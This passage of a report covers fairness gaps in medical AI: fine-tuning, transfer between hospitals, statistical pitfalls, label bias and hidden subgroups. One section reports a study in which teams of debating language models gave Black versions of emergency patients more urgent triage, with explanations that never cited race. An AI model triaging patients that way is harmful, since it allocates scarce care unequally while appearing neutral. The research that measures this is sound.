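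DiMe, a digital medicine society that supports removing race from models, answers the worry about precision by arguing that individual care calls for the specific factors that matter to a patient, and that broad racial categories are a poor substitute. Petersen and colleagues proposed the same remedy for groups whose measurements predict differently. Using the specific factor is clearly better than a racial threshold when that factor is known and measurable, but often it is neither known nor measurable.

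Another approach is to build a separate model for each ethnic group. In *Towards mitigating health inequity via machine learning*, Allery, Pineda-Moncusí and colleagues (2023) used national health records from England to predict heart attacks, strokes and similar events after a Covid-19 infection. Here too, the models ranked patients about equally well in most ethnic groups, as measured by AUROC, but calibration varied by ethnicity and age. Ethnicity-specific models showed potential to improve calibration for some groups. Recalibrating one shared model within each group might have been enough, and it requires much less data than building separate models.

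*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* (Runquist, 2026) describes US federal requirements as narrowing. That leaves more of the decision to health systems, and the paper offers their leaders criteria for when a model should keep race or ancestry as a variable.

Checking whether a threshold treats groups differently requires knowing patients' race, even if the model never uses it. Allery and colleagues note that ethnicity can be missing for as many as one in three people in health records, and they found it for 96 percent of people only by linking several national datasets. In the United States, Medicare officials cut back their collection of race and ethnicity data in July 2025. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that dropping those data from mortality calculations could make thousands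 of dialysis centres appear better or worse with no change in their care.

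## Whether a smaller gap lasts when the model moves to another hospital

Developers measure a gap on patients from particular hospitals, which have their own machines, records and mix of diseases. When fine-tuning closes the gap, the model may have learned something that holds for the group everywhere, such as what cancer looks like on dark skin. It may also have adapted to quirks of the dataset, in which case the gap can reopen at another hospital. Supporters of fine-tuning expect the improvement to last when the model moves, while sceptics expect it to depend on the data. Most of the favourable results can't show who is right, because the researchers tested on patients from the same source as the fine-tuning data.

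The same model can have different gaps between patient groups in different places, even if it hasn't been changed. Lotfinia and colleagues found that racial differences in false positive rate were typically about twice as large in Boston as at Stanford.

### Demographic shortcuts

A demographic shortcut is a rule that links a patient's group to a disease without a clinical reason, because the two occur together in the training data. Networks can learn such rules because images contain so much information about the patient. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites work in which models identified race from only the distribution of grey levels in an X-ray.

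Suppose a hospital runs a cancer clinic for women, so that 30 percent of the women it X-rays have fluid around the lungs, compared with 10 percent of the men. A woman and a man have the same faint shadow, which doubles the odds of fluid. If the model recognises their sex, it gives the woman a risk of 46 percent (odds of 3:7 become 6:7) and the man 18 percent (1:9 becomes 2:9). With a threshold of 40 percent, it flags only the woman. Using sex makes the risks more accurate on average at this hospital, although the model misses more sick men. At a hospital without the clinic, where 20 percent of both sexes have fluid, the model still gives risks of 46 and 18 percent, although the true risk is 33 percent for both patients.

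### 3,456 models from one hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 neural networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere. They trained one network for each combination of four tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random seeds. The tasks were to recognise fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart and X-rays with no finding. They grouped patients by age, sex, race, or sex and race together.

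For the three diseases, the gap was the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients whom the model missed. For "no finding", it was the difference in the false positive rate, the share of sick patients whom the model called healthy.

One of the six methods is ordinary training, which minimises the average error. Two others counteract under-representation, one by drawing patients from every group equally often and the other by giving most weight to the group with the highest error. Two adversarial methods add a second network that is trained to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal numbers, and they penalise the first network when the prediction is correct. One of these takes the patient's diagnosis into account. The last method averages the network's weights over training to make the network more robust in general.

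On other patients from the Boston hospital, the corrections worked. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that the model missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some models closed that gap at a similar AUROC, using either the adversarial method or the one that favours the worst-served group. (For "no finding", smaller gaps came with less even calibration.)

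The outside X-rays came from Stanford, from two collections in Bethesda, Maryland, and from Alicante and Hanoi. The models with the highest AUROC in Boston generally had the highest AUROC elsewhere, but gaps between groups were much less predictable. For each of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, the researchers correlated the models' gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three. It was 0.98 for age gaps in detecting fluid, but −0.50 for gaps by sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung. A developer who chose the collapsed-lung model with the smallest gap by sex and race in Boston would therefore tend to get a larger gap elsewhere.

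In the other eight combinations the correlation was at least 0.5, so a small gap at the original hospital is often a useful sign, though not a dependable one. The correlation measures whether models with smaller gaps at the original hospital also tend to have smaller gaps at the new one, not whether the gaps stayed small. It could be 0.98 even if every gap had doubled.

The evidence on race is also limited, because only one of the five outside collections, Stanford's, recorded it. For age and sex, the researchers merged all five, but the collections differ greatly. For example, a collapsed lung appears in 28.4 percent of the X-rays in one Bethesda collection and 0.3 percent of those from Alicante. Part of an apparent difference between age groups may therefore be a difference between hospitals. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same problem when they pooled patients from Boston and Stanford.

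Yang and colleagues compared training methods but did not test fine-tuning on an under-represented group. However, fine-tuning on one hospital's patients also fits a model to that hospital, and there is no obvious reason to expect its gains to hold up better at another hospital than those of the methods they tested.

### Which group the move affects

To find out where a new gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into three parts:

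gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + change for group 1 − change for group 2

The paper's example is a "no finding" model trained in the ordinary way at Stanford and moved to Boston. At Stanford, its false positive rate, the share of sick patients it called healthy, was 0.1 points lower for women than for men. In Boston, the rate was higher than at Stanford by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, so the gap grew to −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0 points. (The paper gives 3.2, a difference that rounding could just about explain.)

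This split holds by definition for any two groups and any two hospitals, so it shows whose results got worse but not why. The threshold may be part of the reason in this example. The researchers chose the threshold with the best F1 score separately for each dataset, and "No finding" applies to 10 percent of the Stanford X-rays but 40 percent of the Boston ones. A more common label generally favours a threshold that produces more positives, which would raise the false positive rate for both sexes. A hospital that kept the Stanford threshold might have seen a different gap.

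### Does recognising the patient's group cause the gap?

A developer usually has no data from the hospitals that will later use the model, so Yang and colleagues looked for a sign in the Boston data that a model's gaps would stay small at those hospitals. They measured how strongly each model encodes a patient's group by testing how well a simple classifier could recover the group from the model's internal numbers. Models with stronger encoding tended to have larger gaps in Boston, with a correlation of 0.82 for age gaps in predicting "no finding" and 0.71 for racial gaps in detecting fluid.

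The researchers then tried eight rules for choosing a model from its Boston results alone. They applied each rule in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping, and compared the chosen model with the one that had the smallest gap on the outside data. Choosing the model that encoded the least information about patients' group led to smaller outside gaps, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial removal of group information did best. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, exaggerate the certainty. A rank test on 42 settings can't produce a value that small, so the researchers probably ran it on their 1,000 resamples of those settings.

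Studies from 2026 seem to contradict the link between encoding and gaps. Gupta and colleagues found some of the largest racial gaps in the version of their X-ray model from which race was hardest to recover. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, studied foundation models on the Boston collection that Yang and colleagues used. A simple classifier could tell Black from White patients with an average AUROC of 0.83. When the researchers subtracted that information and retrained the last layer, the AUROC for detecting diseases and other findings fell by 0.0015, compared with 0.018 when they subtracted the signs of heart failure. One of the two models that depended most on race had the smallest racial gap.

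The choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement. Gupta et al. and Kim et al. measured gaps in AUROC, while Yang et al. measured gaps in error rates at a threshold. A shortcut that shifts a whole group's scores changes its error rates but not its AUROC. Demographic encoding could therefore affect missed diagnoses but hardly affect how well a model ranks patients. Askari and Golnari (2026) provide some support for this in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. When they erased the information about age, sex and race that a simple classifier could recover from frozen X-ray models, age gaps in the share of sick patients called healthy shrank.

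The experiments also changed different parts of the model. Yang and colleagues trained whole networks, while the 2026 studies froze theirs and trained an added part. Kim and colleagues removed only the information about race that a simple classifier can use, and a more flexible classifier could still predict race afterwards with an AUROC of 0.91.

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between necessary and surplus encoding of a patient's group. If a disease is more common in women, its signs are also a clue to the patient's sex, so a model that detects the signs can't avoid encoding some information about sex. But models trained in the ordinary way encode more of this information than they need. The researchers removed half of the women with fluid in the lungs from a set of Stanford X-rays and trained models to detect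 the condition.

| Training | Recovering sex (AUROC) | Gap in error rates | Detecting fluid (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Men and women made alike overall | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Men and women made alike among the sick and, separately, among the healthy | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

Here, both ways of reducing the encoding helped. On several non-medical datasets with larger differences in outcome rates, making the groups alike overall did harm, in one case raising the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. On this account, the smaller gaps in Yang and colleagues' adversarial models may have lasted at other hospitals because the method removed some, but not all, of the surplus.

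Parikh and colleagues also prove that aligning sick and healthy patients separately still works when disease rates change, since that change alone affects neither sensitivity nor the false positive rate. The proof assumes that sick patients in each group look the same at both hospitals, that healthy patients do too, and that nobody changes the model. A real move often breaks the first two assumptions, since patients may arrive at a later stage of the disease or have their X-rays taken on a different machine.

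### Fine-tuning again at the new hospital

Moving a model to another hospital often lowers its overall performance, whether or not the gaps between patient groups change. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* compared the accuracy of models and human practitioners. In the city or country where they were developed, the models were more accurate than the practitioners (82.9 versus 77.3 percent). Elsewhere, the models were 74.1 percent accurate and the practitioners 76.3 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

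One response is to fine-tune the model on patients from its new location. Researchers tried this in 2025 with health records from Spain and Britain, covering about 1.5 million people aged 65 or over in each country. They trained a neural network in each country to predict who would die within a year, tested it on patients from the other country, and then fine-tuned it on those patients. Moving the models without fine-tuning changed their performance by between −10.9 and +39.5 percent. Fine-tuning improved results in the new country by 1.8 to 15.5 percent and improved calibration. The fine-tuned models still performed 14 to 20 percent worse than models trained in that country from the start, and the researchers concluded that fine-tuning is not yet enough for models of this kind.

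That conclusion may not apply to a single hospital. Training a new model is an excellent alternative with 1.5 million local patients, as it was for the Medicare models, where transfer learning added almost nothing, but a hospital with 2,000 patients doesn't have enough data to do that. The study's summary gives no results by ethnicity or any other patient group, so it provides evidence that local fine-tuning can repair overall performance but no evidence that it narrows gaps.

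Some local datasets may be too small for fine-tuning. Fay, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, adapted X-ray foundation models with few labelled examples. In adults, combining the outputs of several text prompts, which requires no training, scored up to 43 percent higher than both fine-tuning and training a new last layer. The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes into account true and false positives and true and false negatives.

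A developer could instead try giving small groups more weight in the original training data before the model moves. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, tested this on models that predict which heart failure patients will die in hospital. They trained models on either 43,663 hospital stays in Boston or 23,566 earlier stays at Stanford, and tested both on 37,008 Stanford stays from 2021 to 2024. Black patients account for 17 percent of the Boston stays and 8 percent of the Stanford test stays, while Hispanic patients account for 4 percent and 17 percent.

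The researchers gave small groups more weight, repeated their records, or generated artificial patients in two different ways. None of these methods consistently raised AUROC within groups, at the other hospital or at the same hospital a few years later, and they sometimes lowered it. In one type of Boston model, more weight or repeated records raised sensitivity for some groups by up to 3 points at a threshold of 50 percent, but the gain disappeared when the researchers chose the threshold that made the model most accurate on its training data. These methods reuse the few patients a developer already has, so their failure is only weak evidence about fine-tuning on new patients from the destination hospital.

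### What monitoring would have to measure

Few researchers have tracked gaps between patient groups after a model moves to another hospital. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that read pregnancy scans. Of these, 27 tested the model at an outside centre, where accuracy typically fell by about 6 points. Eleven of the 78 compared groups of mothers. None tested a remedy for gaps on patients who arrived after the researchers had fixed their plan.

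A hospital that adopts a model would need each group's sensitivity and false positive rate at the threshold its staff use, not just the gap between groups. In Kumar and Rose's test, an existing equation for heart failure deaths had no gap in sensitivity between racial groups because it identified none of the deaths in any group, yet its accuracy was 93 to 96 percent. The hospital would also need AUROC and calibration by group to tell whether a new threshold or recalibration would be enough, or local fine-tuning is worth trying.

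Performance can also fall because the new hospital has harder cases. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes checking this by scoring how closely each new patient resembles the patients in the original data, then measuring performance separately on those who match. If the model still does well on the matching patients, the different patient mix explains much of the fall. The study reports overall results, but a hospital could make the same comparison within each ethnic group.

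New labels can change a gap too. In *Foundation Models Fail to Close* (2025), one X-ray model tested on the same images had a racial gap in false positive rate of 7.1 points with the original labels and 5.4 points with labels that a large language model had extracted from the radiologists' reports. A hospital that labels its records differently from the developer could therefore measure a smaller or larger gap even though nothing has changed for patients.

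The patient groups that need checking may differ between hospitals. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, found that 64 percent of 73 healthcare studies checked race or ethnicity, while 5 percent checked features of the institution, such as the type of scanner. They also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three tools at Stanford and identified 11 groups at risk, mostly defined by social circumstances or illness. Dividing patients into smaller groups can reveal errors that broad averages hide, but Al Noman and colleagues stress that comparisons between groups must account for how reliable each group's estimate is.

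Monitoring is slow when a patient group is small. If a model's sensitivity is around 80 percent, a hospital needs about 250 sick patients from a group to measure it to within 5 percentage points. At ten such patients a month, that takes about two years. *KAISEN* (2026) tests a quicker method from industrial quality control, called CUSUM. CUSUM keeps a running total of how far the gap in error rates exceeds its expected level and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. A lower limit catches a growing gap sooner but causes more false alarms. The researchers describe their work as exploratory and well short of a validated tool for hospitals.

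According to Yang and colleagues, the developer assesses a model before approval in the United States, and the Food and Drug Administration does not require a test on outside data. In an earlier version of their paper, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), they argue that monitoring a model in use may be worth more than a developer's guarantee. They recommend that hospitals track patients' clinical outcomes as well as the model's errors.

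## How a gap can vanish from a report while patients still face it

Studies usually compare the gap between patient groups before and after fine-tuning. The measured gap can shrink even if the model serves no group better. The developer may have tested too few patients, chosen a measure that misses the problem, or grouped patients in a way that hides it. The records used as correct answers may be wrong for one group. Or the developer may have tested the model alone, although the hospital uses it as part of a larger system.

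### Gaps that come from chance

An AUROC measured on a few patients can be far from its true value. Researchers often calculate the standard error, the typical size of that discrepancy, with a formula by Hanley and McNeil:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)}

Here A is the AUROC, m is the number of patients with the disease and n is the number without it. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the probability that two randomly chosen patients with the disease both score higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the probability that one randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than two randomly chosen patients without it.

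Suppose a test group has 10 patients with the disease and 40 without, and the AUROC is 0.80. Then Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711, and

SE = √[(0.16 + 0.24 + 2.77) / 400] ≈ 0.09

The true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.97.

Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 in each of four groups of this size. The four estimates will still differ by chance, and the gap between the highest and the lowest will average about 0.18. These gaps don't average out to zero because they are never negative. With ten times as many patients in each group, the average gap would be about 0.06. A developer who tested the original model on the small groups and the fine-tuned model on the large ones would probably report that most of the gap had disappeared. Merging the four small groups into two would also shrink the gap.

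*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) uses simulations to show this upward bias in every summary of group differences it considers, including the largest value minus the smallest. Chance can also make a gap seem to shrink over time. If a developer decides to fine-tune a model because a small test showed an unusually large gap, a second test on new patients will tend to show a smaller one, even if the model has not changed.

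Many studies underestimate the role of chance because they count images instead of patients. A model tends to make the same error on several X-rays of one person, so they carry less information than the same number of X-rays from different people. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the recorded race among patients, so that any difference between racial groups was due to chance. They still found a difference in false positive rate, with a p-value below 0.05, in 52 percent of cases when the test treated every image as independent, compared with 5 percent when it accounted for repeated images of the same patient.

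The opposite mistake is to assume there is no gap because the difference is not statistically significant. In Roller and colleagues' mortality model, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.17 higher for White patients than for Black patients, and 0.15 higher for Hispanic patients than for White patients. Only the difference between White and Black patients was significant. Hispanic patients made up 3 percent of the data and Black patients 9 percent, so the test was less likely to detect a difference for Hispanic patients.

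This can make fine-tuning appear successful. Suppose the AUROC gap between two groups is 0.10 before fine-tuning and 0.08 afterwards, with a standard error of 0.045 each time. The p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.08, so researchers could report that the gap is no longer significant, although four fifths of it remains. The relevant test is whether the gap changed, which was also the weak point in Thomsen and colleagues' glucose study.

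To support a claim of equality, researchers must choose the largest difference they would accept and show that the true difference is probably smaller. If a model has an AUROC of 0.80 in both groups and the limit is 0.05, this takes about 170 sick and 680 healthy patients in each group, even if the measured difference is zero. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend this kind of test for future work.

### Measures that miss the problem

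Two groups can have the same AUROC but different error rates, as in the example of two groups that share a threshold. One of Lotfinia and colleagues' models detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. Among X-rays without the condition, it raised false alarms on 34% of those from Asian patients and 11% of those from Hispanic patients. Its racial difference in AUROC was 0.04, which was not significant, so a report that gave only the AUROC would not have shown the difference in false alarms. These figures combine two hospitals, which may exaggerate that difference.

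A fine-tuned model can also have a smaller gap on one measure and a larger one on another. *FairLLaVA* fine-tuned a model that writes radiology reports from chest X-rays, and penalised it during training if a patient's age, sex or race could be inferred from its internal numbers. The table compares the resulting model, also called FairLLaVA, with three others. GREEN is a score based on clinically significant errors, and RadGraph-F1 measures how well the findings and their locations match those in the radiologist's report. Both run from 0 to 100, and the gaps are between the best-served and worst-served racial groups.

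| Model | Overall GREEN | Racial gap in GREEN | Racial gap in RadGraph-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad, an existing medical model | 35.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| FairLLaVA | 34.3 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuned with an older adversarial method | 9.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model | 16.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

FairLLaVA had a much smaller racial gap than LLaVA-Rad in RadGraph-F1 but a somewhat larger one in GREEN. A reader who saw only one of these measures would conclude that the method worked for race or that it failed, depending on the measure. The researchers warn that such gaps vary a lot from sample to sample, so neither conclusion is secure.

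The last two rows show that a model can look fair when it performs poorly for every group. The adversarial method cut the racial gap in GREEN by more than half compared with LLaVA-Rad, but its reports were far worse. Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest racial gaps in the table, but its overall score was less than half of FairLLaVA's.

To avoid rewarding such models, the researchers divide the overall score by one plus the gap. For GREEN and race, the weaker model still comes out ahead, with Qwen2.5-7B getting 5.6 and FairLLaVA 3.1. The researchers call results like this an artefact. The ranking also depends on the units. If the same scores and gaps are written as fractions of 1 instead of points out of 100, FairLLaVA leads with 0.31 to Qwen2.5-7B's 0.16. Printing each group's score is clearer because readers can see both the level and the difference.

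### Groups that hide other groups

A model can have equal results by race and equal results by sex but still fail a particular combination. Suppose a test set includes 100 sick patients of each kind, and the model flags this many of them:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 90 | 70 | 160 of 200 |
| White | 70 | 90 | 160 of 200 |
| Both | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 320 of 400 |

A model can have 80 percent sensitivity for Black patients, White patients, men and women, and still miss three times as many cases in Black women as in Black men. Fine-tuning that equalises results by race and by sex separately could produce this pattern.

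Real models have larger gaps for some combinations of race and sex. In Roller and colleagues' data, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.45 for all Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a chest X-ray model missed disease more often in women and in Black patients, and substantially more often still in Black women. Three radiologists who read some of the same images had smaller gaps than the model.

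*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether correcting a model for each characteristic separately is enough. The models predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital, using data from 160,016 visits to an adult emergency department and 22,222 to a children's hospital, both in Boston. One method adjusts the predicted risks until they match observed admission rates to within one percentage point in every group and every band of risk. The researchers applied it to racial, ethnic and gender groups separately, and then to combinations of those groups. They also trained models to lower the rate of missed admissions in whichever group had the highest rate.

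The table shows the average error across the combined groups. Calibration error is the typical difference between predicted and observed admission rates.

| | No correction | Each characteristic separately | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adults | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, children | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| Missed admissions, adults | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

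Correcting for each characteristic separately gave the combined groups half of the possible improvement in calibration among adults and most of it among children, so some of the error remained.

These are averages across groups, and the smallest groups remain hard to assess. Only 152 of the adult admissions were of Native American patients. Splitting these by gender and keeping half of the data for testing left about 40 admissions per group, so a measured rate of missed admissions could easily be off by five percentage points. The calibration method also skips groups with less than 0.1 percent of visits. At the children's hospital, Native American patients had only 28 visits, so boys, girls or both fell below that minimum.

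Other groups don't correspond to any demographic category. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, trained a network to recognise skin cancer and then sorted the images by appearance into seven clusters. One cluster contained no cancers, and AUROC in the other six ranged from 0.61 to 0.82. The clusters matched patients' age and sex only weakly, so a check by age and sex could miss the clusters where the network performed worst.

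However, the range may be mostly due to chance. The percentages in the paper are consistent with a test set of 995 images in which the best cluster had 7 cancers among 266 images and the worst had 28 among 77. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, six clusters of these sizes would typically show a gap of around 0.2 between the best and worst even if the network performed equally well in all of them.

Masroor and colleagues' training results are more useful. They took six training methods, most of them designed to equalise results between demographic groups, and applied them to the clusters instead. This reduced the average AUROC gap between demographic groups with five of the methods, in the best case from 0.082 to 0.067, but increased it with the sixth, from 0.095 to 0.106. The groups were defined by age, sex and skin type, so the study doesn't show what would happen to gaps between ethnic groups.

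*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) gives a starker example from a model that detects enlarged hearts. In one subgroup the researchers discovered in the data, the model flagged 98 percent of patients with an enlarged heart and also 98 percent of those without one. It was useless for these patients despite its excellent sensitivity. Accuracy ranged from 61 to 92 percent across the discovered subgroups, partly because the share of patients with an enlarged heart also varied, from 8 to 61 percent.

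### Records that miss the same patients

All these checks compare a model's output with recorded outcomes. In Lett and colleagues' adult data, 39 percent of visits by White patients ended in admission, compared with 14 percent of visits by Black patients. Differences in age and illness may explain much of this. But admission is a doctor's decision, and if doctors sent home some Black patients who needed admission, those decisions are still treated as correct when the model is checked. A model could therefore predict admissions equally well for both groups and repeat the doctors' mistakes.

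Diagnoses can have the same problem. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) points out that datasets often count untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less often than another group at the same risk, more of its sick patients are wrongly labeled healthy.

Suppose groups A and B each include 100 people with a disease. Doctors diagnose all 100 in group A. In group B, they diagnose the 50 with typical symptoms but never test the 50 with unusual symptoms, so the records list those 50 as healthy. A developer fine-tunes a model on group B's records and tests it on other records from the same clinics.

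| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: sick patients flagged | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Group B: diagnosed patients flagged | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Group B: undiagnosed patients flagged | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Gap in sensitivity according to the records | 20 points | 0 points |
| True gap in sensitivity | 30 points | 35 points |

Fine-tuning widened the gap because the model learned to classify people with unusual symptoms as healthy. It now misses 45 of the 50 patients whom the doctors missed. The records count those 50 patients as healthy, so the gap disappears from the recorded results, and the recorded false positive rate improves because the model flags fewer of them.

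More test data from the same clinics would give a more precise estimate with the same error. To find the error, the developer has to test a random sample of patients from both groups, or at least compare the labels with a second measure of health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

Labels can be wrong for patients in any group. Roller and colleagues checked the urgency levels in records from a German emergency department and found that about 30 percent were wrong. Such errors could hide a gap or create one, depending on whether they are more common in some groups.

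*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues more generally that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect existing inequalities, even if they represent the population accurately. If the dataset leaves out some kinds of patients, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless researchers state how those patients came to be missing. The paper recommends that researchers state their causal assumptions and adjust for other differences between groups.

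### Testing a model outside the system that uses it

A hospital may combine several models, or several copies of one, and act only on the final output. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) examined teams of language models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care. They didn't fine-tune any models, but they showed how tests of individual components can miss a disparity in the final decision.

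The researchers took 120 real cases from a Boston emergency department and wrote several versions of each, identical except for the patient's race. They gave these to teams made up of five copies of one model. Each copy first gave its own answer, including an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The copies then read other copies' answers and revised their own in two rounds of debate, and a final step combined the results. The researchers tested five families of models and four ways of organising the debate, such as letting each copy read all the others' answers or only those of the copy before it in a chain.

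In all 20 combinations, the team gave the Black version of a patient more urgent care on average. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 of a level, the same as moving 2 to 7 of every 100 patients up by one level. An ordinary comparison of accuracy would not have revealed it, because on the 60 cases with a reference answer, the average error for the Black and White versions never differed by more than 0.044 of a level. Each decision also looked reasonable on its own. In one experiment where two of the models had to explain their answers, the final urgency differed between the two versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

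The researchers call this disparity laundering, because the team's agreement makes a biased decision look neutral. Debate can correct a copy that disagrees with the others, but not a bias they all share. In one case, three of the five copies rated the Black version as more urgent than the White version, and the other two treated the versions alike. After one round of debate, those two agreed with the majority.

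Attempts to correct the decision late in the process failed. Instructing the final step to be fair, or removing all words about race from its input, changed the difference by at most about 0.02 of a level, because the urgency levels it received were already biased. Asking every copy to correct its own bias made the difference larger in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Wang and colleagues also gave each copy in a team a different version of the patient. They report that this reduced the disparity by 67 to 94 percent when every copy could read all the others. But that figure compares the remaining disagreement between copies that saw the Black version and copies that saw the White version with a different measure, the disparity in ordinary teams' final decisions. When the copies formed a chain, the disagreement was larger than the ordinary team's disparity in three of the five model families. Removing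 race from the text at the start was much simpler and eliminated the difference with almost no loss of accuracy, though it might work less well on real records, which can contain other clues to a patient's race.

The direction of the disparity is consistent, but the evidence about its causes is weaker. All 20 combinations use the same 120 cases, so they are not 20 independent confirmations. The researchers also argue that the way a team is organised can enlarge the disparity. However, the disparity in the first answers of one model, Mistral, ranged from 0.02 to 0.09 of a level across experiments, even though those answers came before the debate and so couldn't be affected by how it was organised. Random variation is therefore large enough to explain many of the differences between types of team.

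Wang and colleagues argue that emergency care is limited and that a patient's place in the queue should depend on need, even though more urgent care for Black patients might seem harmless or a useful correction for their longer waits. A hospital that wanted to correct for unequal waits would at least need to know that its software was already making an adjustment.

Their proposed test is to run the complete system once for each version of the same patient and compare the final decisions. This is easy with text, but nobody can change the patient's race in an X-ray and leave everything else the same. *FairLLaVA* approximated the test by pairing each X-ray with a very similar one from a patient in another group who had the same findings. Between such pairs, fine-tuning halved the racial difference in RadGraph-F1, from 13.7 to 6.7 points, but barely changed it in GREEN (24.5 to 23.1).

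Of the 467 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 93 percent compared groups and only 4 percent checked whether a model makes similar predictions for similar individuals. All 467 used retrospective data, so they provide no direct evidence about gaps in systems that hospitals are using.

### What a sound report would contain

A useful report on fine-tuning starts with the number of sick and healthy test patients in each group, including combinations such as Black women. It includes each group's results before and after fine-tuning, on patients the developer didn't use to choose the model. It also identifies the model used for the "before" results, since Gao and Cui's unusual baseline made their improvement look larger. Researchers should choose the measures and groups before they see the results. They should also explain who decided which patients were sick, and whether anyone checked those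 decisions in each group.

The change in the gap needs its own margin of error. Suppose researchers report that fine-tuning reduced the gap in sensitivity between Black and White patients from 12 to 4 percentage points. Among 100 sick Black patients in the test, the fine-tuned model caught 12 whom the original had missed but missed 4 whom the original had caught. Among 400 sick White patients, it gained 12 and lost 12. The gap therefore fell by 8 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 16. Fine-tuning may have closed the whole gap or done almost nothing, and readers can't see that uncertainty if they are given only the gaps before and after.

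No single measure is enough to judge whether the result is acceptable. *KAISEN*, the auditing tool, therefore calculates several measures that can't all be equal across patient groups at once, and leaves the hospital to decide which differences it can't accept. Roller and colleagues propose that every model come with a document, like the leaflet in a medicine packet, that lists performance by patient group, describes the training data and warns about groups with too few patients. They add that disclosure must not become an excuse for using a largely unfair model.

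Guidelines and laws only partly address this problem. Lotfinia and colleagues note that reporting guidelines now ask for results in patient subgroups. Roller and colleagues summarise Article 13 of the EU's AI Act as requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to include its performance for specific groups "when appropriate". That wording leaves room for dispute about when group results are necessary. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

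In September 2026, a national commission in Britain published recommendations for regulating AI in healthcare. The same day, the NHS Race and Health Observatory's *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026) called for developers and health services to involve patients from diverse communities early. Both are non-binding proposals.

Federal requirements in the United States are narrowing, and Runquist urges health systems there to demand this information from vendors before buying a model. Runquist also supplies sample contract clauses and a checklist for auditing models. Most of the evidence behind this advice concerns bias against Black patients, and Runquist identifies gaps in the evidence for other groups.

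## Overall accuracy against equal performance

A hospital that has reliable results for every patient group may still have to choose between a model that is more accurate overall and one that performs more equally across groups. Sometimes the choice is unavoidable because certain measures mathematically can't all be equal across groups, whatever the model. Other conflicts depend on the data and the training method, and a better model can remove them.

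### Measures that cannot all be equal

When a model flags a patient, the doctor needs to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive calls that are right. Let p be the share of a group with the disease, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. The model correctly flags a share ps of the group and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)f, so

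PPV = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

Solving for the false positive rate gives

f = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Suppose a developer wants a sensitivity of 80 percent and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 50 percent, or one false alarm for every correct positive call, in two groups of 1,000 people each. The disease affects 30 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
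| Sick patients | 300 | 100 |
| Sick patients flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Healthy patients | 700 | 900 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 240 | 80 |
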